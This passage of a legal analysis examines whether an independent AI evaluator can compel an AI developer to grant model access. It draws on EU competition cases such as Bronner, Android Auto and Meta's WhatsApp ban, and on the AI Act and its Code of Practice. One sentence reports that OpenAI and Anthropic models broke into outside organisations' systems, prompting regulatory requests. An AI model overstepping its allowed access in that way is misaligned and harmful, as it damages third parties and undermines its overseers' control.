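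Under *Trinko*, an agency's power to order sharing defeats an essential facilities claim. Slovak Telekom's regulatory duty to share instead helped the Commission, which did not have to prove that access was indispensable, the hardest part of its case. The US Supreme Court had asked how much an antitrust suit could add to regulation that already worked. The Court of Justice was concerned with a company's freedom to decide whether to share its own property, which *Bronner* protects and which Slovak Telekom had already lost through regulation.

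The Commission still had to show that Slovak Telekom was dominant and that its terms could harm competition, so the ruling did not make every breach of a sharing rule an abuse. Capacity Media also objects that the ruling encourages dominant companies to refuse outright, since *Bronner* then protects them. A company under a regulatory duty to share cannot lawfully refuse outright, but D could. If D offered E the checkpoints on terms that made them useless, E might avoid *Bronner*, but if D refused outright, *Bronner* would apply.

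The Court of Justice further explained the purpose of *Bronner* in a case about Lithuania's state railway, which had torn up 19 kilometres of track that a customer might have used to switch to a Latvian competitor. According to a commentary on JD Supra, the Court said the *Bronner* conditions protect infrastructure that a company has developed for its own business with its own investments. They did not protect this track, because public funds had paid for it and the railway did not own it, and they would not have applied anyway, because the railway had a regulatory duty to give access. D's checkpoints are close to what *Bronner* was meant to protect, since D made them for its own use with private investors' money.

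### Android Auto

Enel X's JuicePass app helps drivers find and book charging stations. In September 2018 Enel X asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto, which shows phone apps on a car's screen. Google first said that only multimedia and messaging apps were compatible. When Enel X asked again in December, Google cited security and the cost of developing a new template for apps like JuicePass, according to Arnold & Porter (2025). Enel X complained to the Italian competition authority, which later fined Google about €102 million.

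Google appealed, and the Italian court referred the case to the Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2025. It held that access need not be indispensable where a dominant company built a platform for other companies' use as well as its own, so refusing access can be an abuse even if the excluded app does well without it. In *CJEU Ruling Supports Third-Party Access to Dominant Digital Platforms* (2025), Vandenborre, Frese and colleagues read the judgment as especially strict with companies that open an asset to outsiders and later hinder particular ones. Italy's highest administrative court has since upheld the decision against Google, as Conventus Law's *The Administrative Court of Appeal has confirmed the AGCM's decision* reports.

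Google could have justified its refusal if the app would have compromised the platform's security or integrity, or if making it work was technically impossible. The lack of a template did not by itself justify refusing. Google had to develop one within a reasonable time, but could charge an appropriate price for it. According to Linklaters' *Roadblocks*, Advocate General Medina, who advised the Court on the case, had argued that the time and cost of making a template could not justify even a delay.

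D's API is the kind of platform the Court described, so E would not have to show that its account was indispensable. D could still cite security to justify the refusal, but it would have to explain how E's tests endanger the service when thousands of other customers can send the same prompts. A general worry about people who probe safeguards would probably not be enough, particularly if D could limit the tests.

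Whether *Bronner* applies to pre-release testing depends on how D organises it. If D prepares a version of each new model for several outside evaluators, with instructions and a standard contract, E can argue that D built the arrangement for third parties. If D gave E access only as a favour, a court might apply *Bronner*. Security is also a better justification for refusing pre-release access than for refusing the account, because some of the model's safeguards are off during testing.

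*Android Auto* does little to help the evaluator obtain the checkpoints. The duty to develop a template in that case applied to a platform that was already open, and the developer never meant outsiders to use its checkpoints. Even giving access to a few chosen teams, as OpenAI has, is far from opening a platform to app makers.

### Meta's ban on rival AI assistants

The Commission is now applying this approach to AI. Businesses connect their systems to Meta's WhatsApp through an API. On 15 October 2025 Meta banned other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from the API, leaving Meta AI as the only assistant on WhatsApp. In March 2026, after the Commission objected, Meta let the other assistants return for a fee. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said the fee was "not economically sustainable for competitors" (Chan 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI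 chatbots*).

On 9 June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore the old terms for WhatsApp, including free access, within five working days. *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes Meta's conduct as, at first sight, a refusal of access to infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties". If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover.

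Meta complained that the order lets OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free. Its lawyers, Slaughter and May, say it appealed to the General Court in August. The court appears not to have ruled by early December. The Commission published its full decision on 20 October. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that the assistants did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban and that the fee had restored meaningful access. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. The Commission has not yet decided whether Meta broke the law.

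The evaluator could describe its own account in the same way, as something the developer built for third parties and had previously opened to the evaluator. The remedy would also suit the evaluator. The Commission told Meta to restore the terms in force before the ban, so it did not have to design new ones. It also acted within eight months of the ban, much faster than a lawsuit like *Trinko*.

But E could not count on such an order. The Commission has used this power only twice under its current rules, the other time against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. To use it, the Commission must find an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. The assistants on WhatsApp compete directly with Meta AI, but closing one evaluator's account would rarely create a comparable risk. The Commission would have more reason to act if D launched a monitoring tool and closed the accounts of every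 company that sold a competing one.

### The Commission's own access to models

The EU AI Act, which regulates AI systems and the general-purpose models behind them, gives the Commission a more direct route to model access than competition law does. The Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance if the documents it has obtained are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models. For either purpose, the Commission can demand access to the model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

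*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the European Commission adopted in July, provides that this access may cover the weights, the source code and the computers that run the model, and may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The Commission can also make a developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators are testing. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. With the $1 billion in monthly sales assumed earlier, D could owe $360 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation of the Illinois audit law.

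The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Until then it depended on developers' consent, as E does. In May 2026 it welcomed OpenAI's offer of access to GPT-5.5, but Anthropic had not yet agreed to give it access to Mythos (Agence Europe, *European Commission has welcomed OpenAI's intention to give it access to GPT-5.5*).

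The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission asked developers what access they give external evaluators and how they follow up on the evaluators' safety recommendations. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after their models broke into outside organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and that legal experts dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents.

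The Commission does not appear to have announced any order for access to a model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" rather than formal powers. The Commission's power over unreleased models is less certain, because technology companies dispute that the rules apply before a model reaches the market, as Euronews (2026) reported in July.

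### The Code of Practice

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories.

Under the Code's safety chapter, developers commit to having qualified independent evaluators help assess the risks of their most capable models. Exceptions include models similar to one the developer has already shown to be safe, and cases where the developer has searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. After release, developers must give an adequate number of evaluators free access for research on these risks, including access to the model's written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. They must also publish their criteria for choosing evaluators.

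The most useful commitment for E is that signatories will not retaliate, legally or technically, against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing their findings. In return, the evaluators must follow rules such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing users' data. If D had signed the Code and accepted E under it, closing E's account because of a critical report would very probably break that commitment.

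E could not sue D for breaking the Code, however. It could report the retaliation to the AI Office, which might then question whether D was meeting its obligations under the Act. D promises access only to an adequate number of evaluators, so it could replace E. If E had only ever been an ordinary customer, D could say that the promise did not cover E.

### A duty owed to the Commission

The AI Act lets the Commission demand access to D's checkpoints, but E would probably fail if it relied on *Slovak Telekom* to argue that D has therefore already lost its freedom to keep outsiders away from them. Slovak Telekom had to serve the competitors that were complaining about its terms, whereas D has to admit only the Commission and its experts and remains free to refuse E.

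The same mismatch helps E in the United States, because D cannot defeat an essential facilities claim by pointing to access that belongs to someone else. In Europe, it means E must still meet the *Bronner* conditions. A law that gave every qualified evaluator a right of access would help E's case under Article 102 but end its essential facilities claim in the United States.

E could still get access by working for the Commission, which the AI Act now expressly allows to use outside experts. The Commission could not always give outsiders this kind of access. In 2007 the General Court struck down the part of the Microsoft decision that made the company pay for an outside trustee with independent access to its staff, documents and source code, because the Commission had no authority to delegate its powers in that way.

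When the Commission chooses experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, but it could count against the evaluators with the best access, such as the four that signed agreements with OpenAI in November. E might look more independent because D had ended E's testing. D could send the Commission objections to E's appointment but could not veto it. If appointed, E would work on the Commission's questions under a duty of confidentiality, so it might see the checkpoints but be unable to publish what it learned.

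E could also complain to the AI Office about D. The Act gives a formal right of complaint to "downstream providers", companies that build AI systems on another company's model. An evaluator that only tests D's models is not a downstream provider, but it might become one by selling a monitoring tool that runs on D's model.

### Competition among evaluators

One advantage of Article 102 for an evaluator that does not compete with D is that it can cover discrimination between D's customers. In *MEO* (2018), a Portuguese television company complained that the organisation collecting performers' royalties charged it more than it charged a competitor. The royalty collector did not sell television, but the Court of Justice accepted that such discrimination can still be an abuse if it tends to distort competition between the dominant company's customers. The complainant need not prove exactly how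 much business it lost, but a higher price is not enough by itself.

Suppose D lets five evaluators test each new model but excludes E, and an insurer hires one of the five because E cannot test the models the insurer wants to cover. E could argue that D had distorted competition among evaluators, even though D sells no evaluations. This argument fits E's situation better than any US theory about one company acting alone. E would need evidence of lost contracts, and D would answer that E's conduct set it apart from the other five. A court might also decide that *Bronner* governs a complete refusal, since *MEO* was about prices.

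The argument is much weaker for a nonprofit that publishes its reports for free. It may compete with other evaluators for donations and attention, but it has no obvious customers to lose.
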